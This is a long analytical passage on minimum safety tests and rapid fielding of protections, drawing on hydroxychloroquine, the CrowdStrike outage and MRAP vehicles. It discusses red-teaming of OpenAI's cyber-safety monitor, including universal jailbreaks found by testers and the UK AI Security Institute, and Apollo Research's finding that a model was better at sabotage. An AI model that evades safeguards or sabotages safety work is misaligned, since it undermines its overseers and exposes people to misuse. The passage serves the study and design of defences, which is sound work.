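The FDA reviewed hydroxychloroquine and a related malaria drug, chloroquine, before authorising them for hospitalised COVID-19 patients on 28 March 2020. The agency relied on laboratory studies in which the drugs acted against the virus, a brief report on 100 patients in China, and a French survey of 20 patients whose viral load fell within six days. The Chinese report did not specify its comparison group, and the French researchers had not assigned patients at random. Doctors knew the drugs' risks from years of using them to treat malaria, lupus and arthritis, so the harm test looked easy to pass.

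The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June. By then a randomised trial of 150 patients had found that hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus no better than standard care, and a larger trial had found no effect on deaths, length of stay or the need for ventilation. FDA reviewers also found a mistake in the original reasoning. The laboratory studies had measured the drug's concentration in the fluid around the cells, but the original reasoning compared this with the much higher total concentration in lung tissue. On a like-for-like comparison, the authorised doses were too low to work, and an adequate dose would have been too toxic.

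The agency concluded that it was no longer reasonable to believe the drugs may be effective, and that their benefits did not outweigh risks such as serious heart problems. Those risks were already known, but they were acceptable only while the drugs were expected to help. Reviewers could have found the mistake about concentrations in March, without any new patient data, so the case supports careful desk review as much as it supports longer trials. The authorisation was sensibly limited to patients who could not join a clinical trial, so it did not compete with the research that settled the question.

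### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Software has no equivalent of the FDA, so the company that makes a protective update usually sets its own minimum test. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) gives the number as over 8.5 million.

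CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, receives two kinds of update. New program code goes through long testing, including certification by Microsoft. Detection rules, which the program reads as data, go out much faster so that Falcon can recognise new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 input fields when the program supplied only 20 values.

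Nobody noticed the error for five months because the rules used in testing and the first few released to customers accepted anything in the 21st field. One of the rules sent out on 19 July required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list into other memory and crashed Windows.

The program lacked a bounds check, which confirms that a list has an entry before the program reads it. CrowdStrike added one six days after the crash. The company's tool for validating new rules also assumed 21 inputs and passed the faulty rule. Nobody had run a test with a specific value in the last field. The earlier releases had given false confidence because none of them had used the broken part.

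CrowdStrike concluded that it should also release such rules in stages. A new rule now goes to a small group first and then to larger groups. At each stage, CrowdStrike waits to collect data, and it can reverse the change. Computers crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of notification, so the first group would probably have revealed the fault quickly. If that group had contained 1% of the 8.5 million machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. Four stages an hour apart would have delayed protection for the last customers by a few hours.

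An organisation that has no time for a long trial can still test a measure for harm by releasing it in stages. If 85,000 machines run an update without a crash, the 3/n rule puts the crash rate on similar machines below about 1 in 28,000. CrowdStrike had tested Falcon's rules more lightly than its code, although Falcon runs so deep inside Windows that a bad rule could stop the whole machine. Even for a small change, the amount of testing needed depends on what the change could break.

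### A minimum safety rating for counter-drone weapons

Some people want to do most testing after release. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (MDAA), a US advocacy group, argues that drones change in days while new weapons against them take months or years to reach soldiers. MDAA's *Fielding c-UAS Effectors at the Speed of Relevance* (2026) proposes that a counter-drone weapon should go to soldiers once it has a minimum safety rating and has shown basic usefulness. The rating would mean the weapon will not harm its operator or create unacceptable risk to others nearby. Soldiers would then use it, and the military would collect data, test it against newer drones and improve it.

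The proposal keeps the harm test and cuts the benefit test to a minimum, which is sensible if the alternative is no protection. MDAA argues that even a weapon that performs poorly will produce useful data, but it offers no field results and doesn't say how much "basic utility" is enough. A unit that trusts a poor weapon may also take risks it would otherwise avoid. Some harms appear only when many units use a weapon together, such as a jammer that interferes with friendly radios. Giving each new weapon to a few units first would catch some of these problems, just as sending CrowdStrike's faulty update to a few computers first would have caught the fault.

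Learning from a safeguard in use depends on seeing when it fails. Soldiers know when a drone gets through their defenses, but someone who gets dangerous help from an AI model has no reason to tell its developer.

### Why AI developers need a stricter benefit test

AI developers also need a stricter benefit test because they can choose not to expose people to the threat. Let λ again be the monthly harm without protection, e the measure's effectiveness, and s the monthly harm the measure causes. If people cannot avoid the threat, a measure that delays nothing else is worth using when λe > s, so its effectiveness must exceed s/λ. If the threat causes 10 units of harm a month and the measure causes 1, the measure must be more than 10% effective.

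A release is worthwhile only if its monthly benefits b exceed the remaining harm, λ(1 − e), so the minimum effectiveness is 1 − b/λ. With the same 10 units of harm and benefits worth 4 units a month, the safeguard has to stop more than 60% of the misuse. A safeguard that stops 30% would be well worth giving to a soldier, but a release that relied on it would do more harm than good.

The safeguard must also pass a test for the harm it causes, because false alarms can block doctors or people repairing security flaws. A company can often correct these mistakes quickly, since the people it has blocked will complain.

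### What a developer can measure before release

Developers can get three kinds of evidence within weeks: error rates for their classifiers, the results of attacks by experts, and an estimate of how much misuse would remain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has figures for the first two. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" for cyberattacks.

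OpenAI screens its traffic with a fast classifier that picks out anything related to cybersecurity, then a slower model that checks whether that content is dangerous. On examples chosen to be difficult, the second step caught 88.8% of dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. Ordinary traffic contains easier cases, so the second step should catch a larger share of dangerous answers there. But dangerous answers are also far rarer in ordinary traffic, so an even smaller share of flagged answers could be dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms can overload reviewers and delay the detection of real attackers.

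For the expert tests, which ran between December 2025 and January 2026, OpenAI paired the second step with earlier models and hired people to try to defeat it. In one campaign, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and found six that worked on every example, or about one per 229 hours. In the other, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous material the monitor missed and found 132 confirmed cases, or about one per 16 hours.

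These averages make the safeguard look stronger than it was against skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex with the monitor switched on. The jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of the test requests, with up to 200 tries allowed for each. The less skilled groups among OpenAI's own testers spent longer and found no complete jailbreak. A minimum test should therefore specify the kind of attacker as well as the number of hours.

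OpenAI went ahead with the release, arguing that universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, that its monitoring would still catch many people who used one, and that it could quickly fix any that were publicly reported. These arguments may be right, but hours of testing alone cannot show whether the remaining misuse is acceptable.

### A safety case step by step

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn such results into an estimate of risk. The hypothetical developer in the paper wants to show that its AI assistant adds less expected harm per year than a set threshold, T.

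Setting the minimum test begins with choosing the route to harm that matters most. The example attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. Experts must also judge that the assistant cannot raise the risk above the threshold by any other route.

Next, experts write a set of dangerous requests that such a person would need answered, and paid testers try to get the answers. The developer records how long each tester spends getting past the safeguards and does not ban any of them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds this to the testers' times.

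The developer then estimates how many attackers would give up. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected harm a year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards change p(t) by using up the attacker's time. If an attacker facing no safeguards makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time the attacker spends evading the safeguards. The harm the assistant adds is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

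In this hypothetical example, the safeguards double the time an attacker needs, so six months of work achieves only what three months would with an unguarded model.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 6 months | 10% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
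| Average | | 0.6% | 3.1% | 1.1% |

The unguarded model adds 2.5 percentage points to the average chance of success, and the safeguarded one adds 0.5. With 20 attempts a year, that means one extra success every two years without the safeguard and one every ten years with it. The developer has to decide beforehand whether one extra success every ten years is below its threshold.

The developer's policy is to release the assistant only if the estimate is below the threshold, keep testing after release, and repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimate is heading above the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time to do the work.

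The finished safety case joins these pieces into a chain of claims: that the assistant adds risk only through the chosen route, that the safeguards and policies keep that risk below the threshold, and that the developer will keep the safeguards in place. These claims rest on narrower ones that someone can dispute, for example that the testers are more capable than a typical novice, or that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

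Much of the evidence for these claims is expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs, though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also don't solve the problem of fast attacks. A one-month grace period may suit a weapon that takes months to build, but the attacker who targeted PaperCut needed less than four hours to reach a first victim.

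The method still helps interpret the result for GPT-5.3-Codex. Ten hours is about an eighth of two working weeks, so a safeguard that takes only that long to jailbreak would deter few people willing to make a serious attempt. A novice would probably need longer than the institute's experts, and 200 tries at a dangerous request might get their account banned. But a novice could also copy a published jailbreak in minutes.

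### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex started a public argument over whether the company had met its own minimum test. Fortune reported that OpenAI's framework bars the release of a "High" model without safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 has made such frameworks binding since January 2026.

Days after the release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that law, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nobody disputed that OpenAI had safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists training the model to refuse malicious requests and using monitors to send risky traffic to a less capable model. The Midas Project said the "High" rating also required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging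 safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous and it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined strong cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged from indirect tests and its internal experts' opinion that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

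Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Nolan.

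In its reply, OpenAI argued that the model cannot do the harm, so extra safeguards are unnecessary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this kind of argument an inability safety case. It needs a good test of ability, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. Some results in its system card count against the claim of inability. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better at sabotage than any it had tested before. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely on inability, although it also found low rates of covert behaviour.

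Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on how a court would read the framework. The problem for risk management is that OpenAI explained the condition that exempted its model only in the document that accompanied the release. The FDA, by contrast, announced its 50% mark for vaccines months before it saw any trial results, so nobody could adjust the mark to fit them.

### Whether an imperfect test is good enough

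Some critics think the frameworks would be inadequate even if companies followed them fully. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. Companies have since revised several of them. The three argue that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and then treat the list as complete. The companies also treat the results of tests of a model's abilities as an upper limit, although a test can only show the least that a model can do. None of the companies gave a number for the risk it expected to remain or the risk it would accept.

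Collman and colleagues give Anthropic's March 2025 policy as one example. In it, Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Anthropic also promised a compelling case that the threats it had not evaluated posed no substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that these two statements conflict, because not understanding a danger is no evidence that it is small.

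The usual reply is that risk management in a new field has to start imperfect and improve. Frontier Model Forum says AI safeguards are at an early stage and expects developers to update their methods as understanding grows. An analysis by the California State Assembly quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. OpenAI similarly called safety cases "an aspirational north star" in September 2026 and said they were hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express.

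Collman and colleagues accept that most industries learned by trial and error. Carmakers sold mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt, and society survived the mistakes. They think AI is different because the worst outcome is human extinction, after which nobody could improve the framework. Their disagreement with the gradual approach is therefore mostly about how bad the first failure could be. For account theft or ordinary fraud, an imperfect test that improves each month seems acceptable. For a danger that could kill millions, the gradual approach works only if the company limits exposure while it learns.

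The two sides are closer on method. Collman and colleagues want companies to put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and update it. Clymer and colleagues show one way to calculate such a number for a single kind of misuse, though not for dangers nobody has thought of.

It also matters who checks the number. A company that approves its own safety case is much like the makers of antibody tests in March 2020, although some AI developers do let government institutes test their models first. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants independent assessment before release, with safety cases at its core. An outside assessor could also require the company to use the pessimistic end of an uncertain estimate. If a company's limit is a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe and its estimate runs from 0.01% to 1%, it has not yet shown that its safeguard passes. It can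 keep access narrow until better evidence brings the top of that range below the limit.

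## Buying and fielding urgent military protection

Once a measure passes its minimum test, somebody still has to pay for it, build it, get it to the people who need it, install it and keep it working. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US commanders submitted more than 7,000 urgent requests for equipment, according to *Fulfillment of Urgent Operational Needs* (2009), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon. Auditors later examined some of these requests to find which steps took the most time.

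### How a request becomes equipment

Normal US procurement is slow partly because officials mostly finish one step before starting the next. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010) puts the average time to validate a requirement at up to ten months. Developing and buying the equipment usually takes two years or more, and nearly two years pass between planning a budget and starting to spend it. For an urgent operational need, officials follow similar steps but shorten some and run others at the same time.

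| Step | Normal procurement | Urgent operational need |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Planners study gaps in what the forces can do | A colonel or more senior officer reports a present danger |
| Validation | A long review of the requirement | Commanders in the theatre, the regional command and headquarters each review the request |
| Funding | The yearly budget | Money from other programmes or from wartime appropriations |
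| Contract | Usually a full competition | Often an existing contract, a single supplier or a price agreed later |
| Testing | Full tests before troops get the equipment | Essential tests first, the rest during production |
| Fielding | After testing | As soon as the first items are ready |
| Support | A long-term plan for repairs and parts | Often the maker's own technicians at first |

In 2004 Congress added a further shortcut. The Secretary of Defense can use it only after missing equipment has led to combat deaths, so it comes too late to prevent the first ones. The Secretary can then appoint a senior official to buy the equipment, aiming to sign a contract within 15 days. That official can waive rules on setting the requirement, testing the equipment and choosing the supplier. The law limited such purchases to $100 million a year. GAO found that the Pentagon had used this power only four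 times since fiscal year 2005. The armed services showed little interest in asking for it, and no single office was responsible for deciding when to use it.

The number of requests caused delays too. The Army received about 20 a year before the wars and almost 300 a month by 2010. Many of the officers who wrote and reviewed them had not been trained to do so.

### Why the first MRAP request stalled

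The best-known urgent purchase is the mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle, or MRAP, which has an armoured, V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below. On 17 February 2005 a Marine Corps general requested 1,169 of them for Iraq.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) says that the Pentagon already knew before 2003 that mines were the main threat to vehicles in this kind of war. It also knew that V-shaped hulls could cut mine injuries by as much as 70% and almost eliminate deaths.

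In June 2005 the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in the theatre with the M1114, a Humvee armoured at the factory. This was the fastest way to improve protection because the M1114 was already in production. The command that handled urgent requests treated the decision as an answer to the MRAP request and stopped processing that request in August. It had not drawn up a plan, looked for money or put the request to the council that could have approved it. It also did not suggest using the joint process that the Pentagon had set up in July for needs shared by several services. But the M1114 did not adequately protect crews from bombs under the vehicle, which were becoming more common.

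Buying the M1114 as an interim safeguard was reasonable, but it was a mistake to let the purchase end the search for something better. That left the delay d in the break-even rule with no end date.

Commanders asked again, this time through the joint process, for 185 vehicles in May 2006 and 1,000 more in July. The Marine Corps signed a first contract, with a single maker, in November 2006, 21 months after the original request. The first units had working vehicles in October 2007, about 33 months after that request. If the Corps had signed in August 2005 and moved at the same pace, the first units would have had working vehicles around July 2006. That is a best case, because the Corps could not have counted on the money and priority the programme later received. The inspector general investigated a claim that Marines had died because of inaction, and criticised the handling of the request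 but found no criminal negligence.

### Building the vehicles while testing them

The Navy's head of acquisition approved production of the MRAP in February 2007. In May, Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, made it the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, so suppliers had to fill its orders before most others. The Army waived a rule that restricted foreign armour steel, and the Pentagon paid to expand production of steel and tyres. Some makers bought steel at their own risk before they had orders.

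No company could build enough vehicles alone, so the Marine Corps gave contracts to nine. It set few requirements, accepted only existing designs and ordered four test vehicles from each maker. One maker could not deliver its test vehicles in time and another's did not meet the minimum requirements, so the Corps ended both contracts. Five makers eventually received almost all the orders. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2009), a GAO testimony to Congress, reports that 10vehicles had been built by the end of February 2007, 1,278 by October and 6,935 by March 2008.

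Testing began in March 2007 and became harder over three overlapping phases. In the first, testers checked the vehicles' protection and driving, and let a few users try them. In the second, testers used the full blast the military wanted the vehicles to withstand, and added radios and other electronics. In the third, they used newer kinds of bomb and drove each vehicle 12,000 miles. The Corps based each round of orders partly on the results so far. It ordered thousands of vehicles before the start of operational testing, in which troops use equipment on realistic missions.

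This gamble wasted few vehicles. By GAO's count, the Corps had ordered 14,173 vehicles by mid-2008, and 110 (0.8%) came from two makers whose vehicles proved unfit to field. The Corps kept the loss small by ordering a few vehicles from each maker and buying in bulk only from those that had passed the early tests.

The vehicles arrived without radios or bomb jammers, which government workers installed in Charleston, South Carolina. The services used different equipment and the makers used different layouts, so the workers had to learn 27 main configurations. The first ten vehicles waited almost 14 days for work to start, and the work took another 14. A year later the workers handled 276 vehicles in a week, and each vehicle took under ten days on average. Installing the equipment took less than two of those days, so the vehicles, like the Australian hospital's patches, spent most of the time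 waiting. Much of the waiting arose because makers delivered at the end of the month, and the programme office reduced it by asking for weekly deliveries.

By July 2009 the makers had built 16,204 vehicles and the military had fielded 13,848, for about $22.7 billion. Sullivan judged the schedule and performance very good overall. He thought other programmes could copy the proven technology, the short list of requirements, the competition and the government's control of final installation. Since only one programme can have top priority, others could not count on the same priority or nearly unlimited money.

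### What the haste cost

Road tests found faults in reliability, handling or safety in every maker's vehicles. Some faults required design changes, which could mean refitting thousands of vehicles that troops already had. Army evaluators rated all the versions as survivable, but criticised their size, weight and mobility, and the areas around them that their guns could not reach. Most of the more than 300 soldiers surveyed were satisfied with the vehicle's protection and found it good for convoys and clearing roads of bombs, but thought it poorly suited to narrow city streets and rough ground. These limits became a serious problem in Afghanistan, so the Pentagon bought a lighter, all-terrain version.

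Using several makers had sped up production, but it made repairs harder. The Army alone would have more than 10,000 vehicles of five makes, and each make had some parts and procedures of its own. The original contracts were written for a small, short-lived fleet and provided one company technician for every ten vehicles. A fleet of 15,000 would have required 1,500 technicians, so the Pentagon began to train its own mechanics.

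The military had also bought the MRAP fleet before knowing what it would cost to keep. GAO notes that developing and producing a weapon usually accounts for about 28% of its lifetime cost. If that were true of the MRAP, a purchase of $22.7 billion would imply a lifetime cost of about $81 billion. The total could be far lower if the military retired the vehicles early, but there was no official estimate in 2008.

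The threat also changed during the programme. When the military added armour to Humvees, insurgents built bigger bombs and began to use charges that fire a slug of metal through heavy armour. In December 2007, before the first MRAP had finished its tests, the military ordered test vehicles for a stronger model. Time magazine later described this contest between bombs and armour as a "constant seesaw". More armour also adds weight, making a vehicle with poor mobility even less mobile.

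### How many lives the MRAP saved

Official estimates of the lives saved by the MRAP varied widely. *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs* reports that the military once put the number as high as 40,000, which a senior defence official later called overstated. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* gives a revised minimum of more than 2,000. The programme eventually bought about 27,000 vehicles for $45 billion, so each life saved would have cost about $1.1 million on the first estimate and $22.5 million on the second.

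The claims about individual attacks also differed. The inspector general reported that a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP than in an armoured Humvee. Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) quotes a Pentagon claim that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion. These figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict, but neither is a count of lives saved.

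Two economists, Rohlfs and Sullivan (Ryan Sullivan, not the GAO official), tried to measure that directly in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (2013). They sorted vehicles into light, medium (including armoured Humvees) and heavy (including MRAPs) protection. The Army replaced light vehicles with medium ones mainly from late 2005 to early 2008, and medium ones with heavy ones from late 2007 through 2008.

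For each unit i in month t, they modelled deaths as

deaths = a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + a₃q₃ + controls + random error,

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the numbers of light, medium and heavy vehicles the unit had. The difference a₃ − a₂ is then the change in monthly deaths when a unit swaps one medium vehicle for a heavy one. The controls included the number of troops and, in various versions, the month, the province and lasting differences between units. The researchers estimated the effects separately for infantry, armoured and cavalry units, support units and others.

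Medium vehicles saved lives in infantry units at a cost of $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life saved. The two economists' preferred estimates were below $7.5 million, their limit for good value. Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* quotes an earlier essay in which they estimated that one life was saved for every seven medium vehicles. Medium vehicles did not reduce deaths in support units. Heavy vehicles cost about $600,000 each, three times as much as medium ones, and replacing medium vehicles with them did not appreciably reduce deaths.

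The MRAP programme office objected strongly. Gayl (2013), a Marine Corps science adviser who had accused the Corps of acting too slowly on the 2005 request, criticised the study in *Incomplete Rohlfs--Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* for leaving out what killed each soldier and not comparing how well the vehicles survived attacks. He wanted researchers to examine casualties attack by attack. He also argued that the Army had hundreds of heavy vehicles at a time when the study's data showed none.

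Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, agreed that a crew is safer in a heavy vehicle when a bomb goes off, but replied that comparing attacks ignores how people respond to the vehicle. Insurgents may turn to soldiers on foot, and soldiers may take more risks. When armoured and cavalry units received heavy vehicles, they used their wheeled vehicles more and their tanks less.

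Suppose ten soldiers in a unit die in vehicles and five die on foot. If a new vehicle cuts the deaths inside it by three-quarters, but attacks on foot soldiers and the resulting deaths double, total deaths fall from 15 to 12.5. A study of attacks on vehicles would show a 75% reduction in deaths, although the unit's total fell by only 17%.

The two economists conceded that their Army-wide vehicle totals had missed some heavy vehicles, but they thought the number was too small, compared with the 8,500 that the Army had at the peak, to change their conclusion. They also pointed out that Army casualties had begun to fall before many of its heavy vehicles arrived, so the fall in deaths alone does not show that the MRAP worked.

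Their method is better suited to studying total deaths, but it may have missed a real benefit. Violence was already falling when the heavy vehicles arrived, which left fewer deaths to prevent and made a modest effect hard to detect. Commanders may also have sent the best-protected vehicles on the most dangerous missions, and controls for month and province would only partly correct for that. Their sample covered about a fifth of Army units in the theatre and about a third of a typical unit's vehicles. If safer vehicles let troops carry out more missions, that was also a benefit, even with no change in deaths.

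The dispute also affects how to judge the 2005 decision to stop the MRAP request. If Rohlfs and Sullivan are right, the armoured Humvee gave infantry most of the available protection, and the decision led to fewer deaths than its critics believe. If the attack-by-attack figures are more reliable, the delay led to many deaths. The Marine Corps did not know in 2005 which was true, and it never compared the two vehicles.

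### Other urgent purchases

The MRAP had a priority that almost nothing else received, so ordinary urgent requests are a better guide to how the procedure performs. GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012) examined projects that answered joint requests approved between April 2008 and December 2010. Of the 30 with enough data, 26 met or expected to meet the Pentagon's two-year fielding target, though seven of those 26 had not yet fielded anything. Nineteen of the 30 were behind their own schedules, 12 of them by three months or more.

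These figures count time from when the Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior officer, validates the request. The Marine request of February 2005 did not reach that stage, so it would never have counted as late. An audit of 29 Marine Corps requests, described in POGO's *Government Audit*, found that identifying and validating a solution took about six months on average, which the auditors called excessive.

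Buying an existing product was slower at first than developing a new one. The table gives median times for the 21 projects that had fielded something.

| Type of solution | Validation to contract | Contract to first use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing product | 9.5 months | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| Modified product | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| New technology | 2 months | 9 months | 11 months |

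The four projects that developed new technology had a head start because they built on work already under way, and three of them answered the same request. Buyers of existing products more often had to begin by choosing one and finding the money, but they were much faster once they signed a contract. Eight of the projects that used existing or modified products kept to their schedules, while none of the four technology projects did. A planner who wants speed should therefore choose proven equipment and start looking for it before the request is approved. One MRAP maker similarly guessed that the army would need a tow truck for disabled MRAPs and developed one in advance, and the truck reached troops within six months of validation.

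GAO's earlier review of 23 requests found that money was the main cause of delay in 11 of them. Getting communications equipment to troops in Afghanistan took 474 days, and officials spent 131 of those days deciding which service would pay. Another request, for a device to detect buried bombs, took 435 days because the technology was still experimental. GAO did not choose the 23 cases at random, so the proportions may not hold for all requests.

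The review also found that the joint process had no formal way for commanders to report whether the equipment worked. The military used Angel Fire, an airborne system for countering roadside bombs, for more than 18 months although it did not meet the troops' needs. Angel Fire could still have counted as a success under the two-year target, because a count of days doesn't show whether equipment works.

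The Defense Science Board concluded that one process cannot serve all the Pentagon's needs. It recommended a rapid path for proven technology, which would deliver in two to 24 months, and a deliberate path for anything that needs substantial development. Officials would sort each request when it arrived, because some are for a specific item that the military can simply ship. The goal of the rapid path would be a "75 percent solution" that was good enough to meet the immediate danger.

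The board thought rapid and ordinary acquisition needed separate organisations and budgets because the Pentagon rewards staff for following complex procedures exactly and punishes them for bypassing any. It proposed a new agency that would take over the existing improvised offices. A new agency can also add another approval step, and GAO later counted at least 31 bodies that managed urgent needs. But leaving rapid work to the ordinary system risks repeating what happened in 2005, when a command stopped using a procedure that was satisfactory on paper.

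### The Snatch Land Rover

British troops in Iraq had a similar problem. Many patrolled in the Snatch, a lightly protected Land Rover that the Army had used in Northern Ireland. It could not withstand large roadside bombs. The official Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that the Ministry of Defence had been slow to respond to these bombs. Work to find another protected patrol vehicle had begun before 2002, but the ministry did not order one until July 2006, after ministers intervened. It chose the Mastiff, which was based on one of the American mine-resistant designs.

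The inquiry found that money was not a direct barrier. It was unclear which person or department was responsible for identifying the gap and arguing for something to fill it. Many people could therefore know that the Snatch was inadequate without anyone having to act.

It also found that British Army leaders were focused on a long-term programme for a new family of armoured vehicles, which seems to have kept them from dealing with the immediate need. The US Marine Corps had made the opposite mistake, letting an interim safeguard stop work on the complete solution. Either mistake can happen if the same people are responsible for both solutions and treat them as alternatives. An organisation can reduce the risk by making one person responsible for the immediate gap and another for the long-term programme, and by requiring a senior official to sign any decision to stop work on either.

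### Whether "rapid" programmes are fast enough

In 2015 Congress created the middle tier of acquisition, a permanent route between urgent requests and normal procurement for programmes that should take two to five years. One branch must produce a working prototype within five years of an approved requirement. The other, for proven technology, must start production within six months and finish fielding within five years.

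The five-year deadline for middle-tier programmes is long for protection against an enemy who adapts, though it is short for a fighter aircraft. The first MRAP units were ready 33 months after the original request, including 21 months before anyone signed a contract. A middle-tier programme could take almost twice as long and still meet its deadline, which excludes the time spent getting the requirement approved.

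The Pentagon has recently tried to buy counter-drone equipment faster. In September 2024 it announced the second phase of Replicator, an effort to field equipment quickly. The goal was to better protect important bases against small drones within 24 months of receiving the money. In August 2025 it set up a joint task force to speed up counter-drone buying. The task force's director can approve up to $50 million for a single project, which should prevent some arguments about who pays.

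These targets are still much longer than the days or weeks in which drones can change, but a buyer does not need to replace everything that quickly. A radar, power supply or gun mount may remain useful for years, while the software that recognises a drone or jams its signal may need to change within days. Similarly, the MRAP's V-shaped hull remained useful for years, but the armour on its sides soon needed strengthening. A two-year programme can therefore be fast enough for the hardware if the contract lets the military update the software and swap parts without starting a new procurement, but it is too slow if each update requires one.

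Buying a few systems from each of several makers first, as the Marine Corps did, also helps because troops can find out which ones work before the Pentagon commits most of its money. The drawback is that units later have to maintain many kinds of equipment and make them share one picture of the sky. A buyer can limit this problem by requiring common interfaces from the start and leaving the rest of the design open.

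### What carries over to AI safeguards

AI developers already meet some of the conditions that helped the MRAP. They can build an interim safeguard from proven parts, such as classifiers, identity checks and limits on what a model can access, without waiting for new research. They can also give safety work top priority, as Anthropic did when it moved more than 100 employees to it and OpenAI did when it paused training. A developer can spend its own money without another organization's permission, so it should be easier for it to avoid a dispute like the 131-day argument over who pays.

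Having several suppliers would help less. Two classifiers from different teams may catch different attacks, but a supplier needs close access to the model to build or test some safeguards, such as probes, and the developer may not want to give that access. Each extra safeguard also needs maintenance, much as each of the MRAP's five makes did. The developer would have to take charge of fitting the parts together, as the Pentagon did in Charleston.

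AI safeguards lack a stable test because attackers invent new jailbreaks and the model itself changes. Engineers testing a vehicle could set off a known charge under the hull and measure the effect on the crew compartment, and a hull that passed would react in much the same way to the same charge a year later. Ordering thousands of vehicles during testing was reasonable partly because the early tests measured the protection that mattered most. A developer that releases a model during testing has less reason to trust its early results, and the release creates new exposure.

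Marines who drove the vehicles could report that the armour was inadequate, and their commanders asked three times before somebody acted. People who might be harmed by misuse of an AI model have no such channel and usually don't know they are exposed. The developer therefore has to notice gaps in protection, pay to close them and judge whether it has done enough, even when this would delay its own product. It can at least avoid the confusion over the Snatch by making a named executive responsible for each known gap, with the power to hold back a release until the gap is closed.

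## Keeping AI safeguards current after release

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can fix gaps in its safeguards while the model is in use. How much this protects people depends on how quickly the developer finds and fixes each gap.

A classifier that nobody updates can do badly against unfamiliar attacks. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard, a widely used safeguard classifier, on 100 dangerous requests. It caught 72% of them in plain language, but when the researchers disguised the same requests with three kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data, it caught 50%, 20% and 12% respectively.

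### How the update loop works

To keep up, a developer repeats the same steps. The developer detects misuse or receives a report of a weakness, confirms the problem is real, generates similar examples, and retrains or adjusts the classifier. The developer then tests the new version for false alarms, deploys it and checks again. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated version of this process at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a safeguard classifier and employs some of the researchers.

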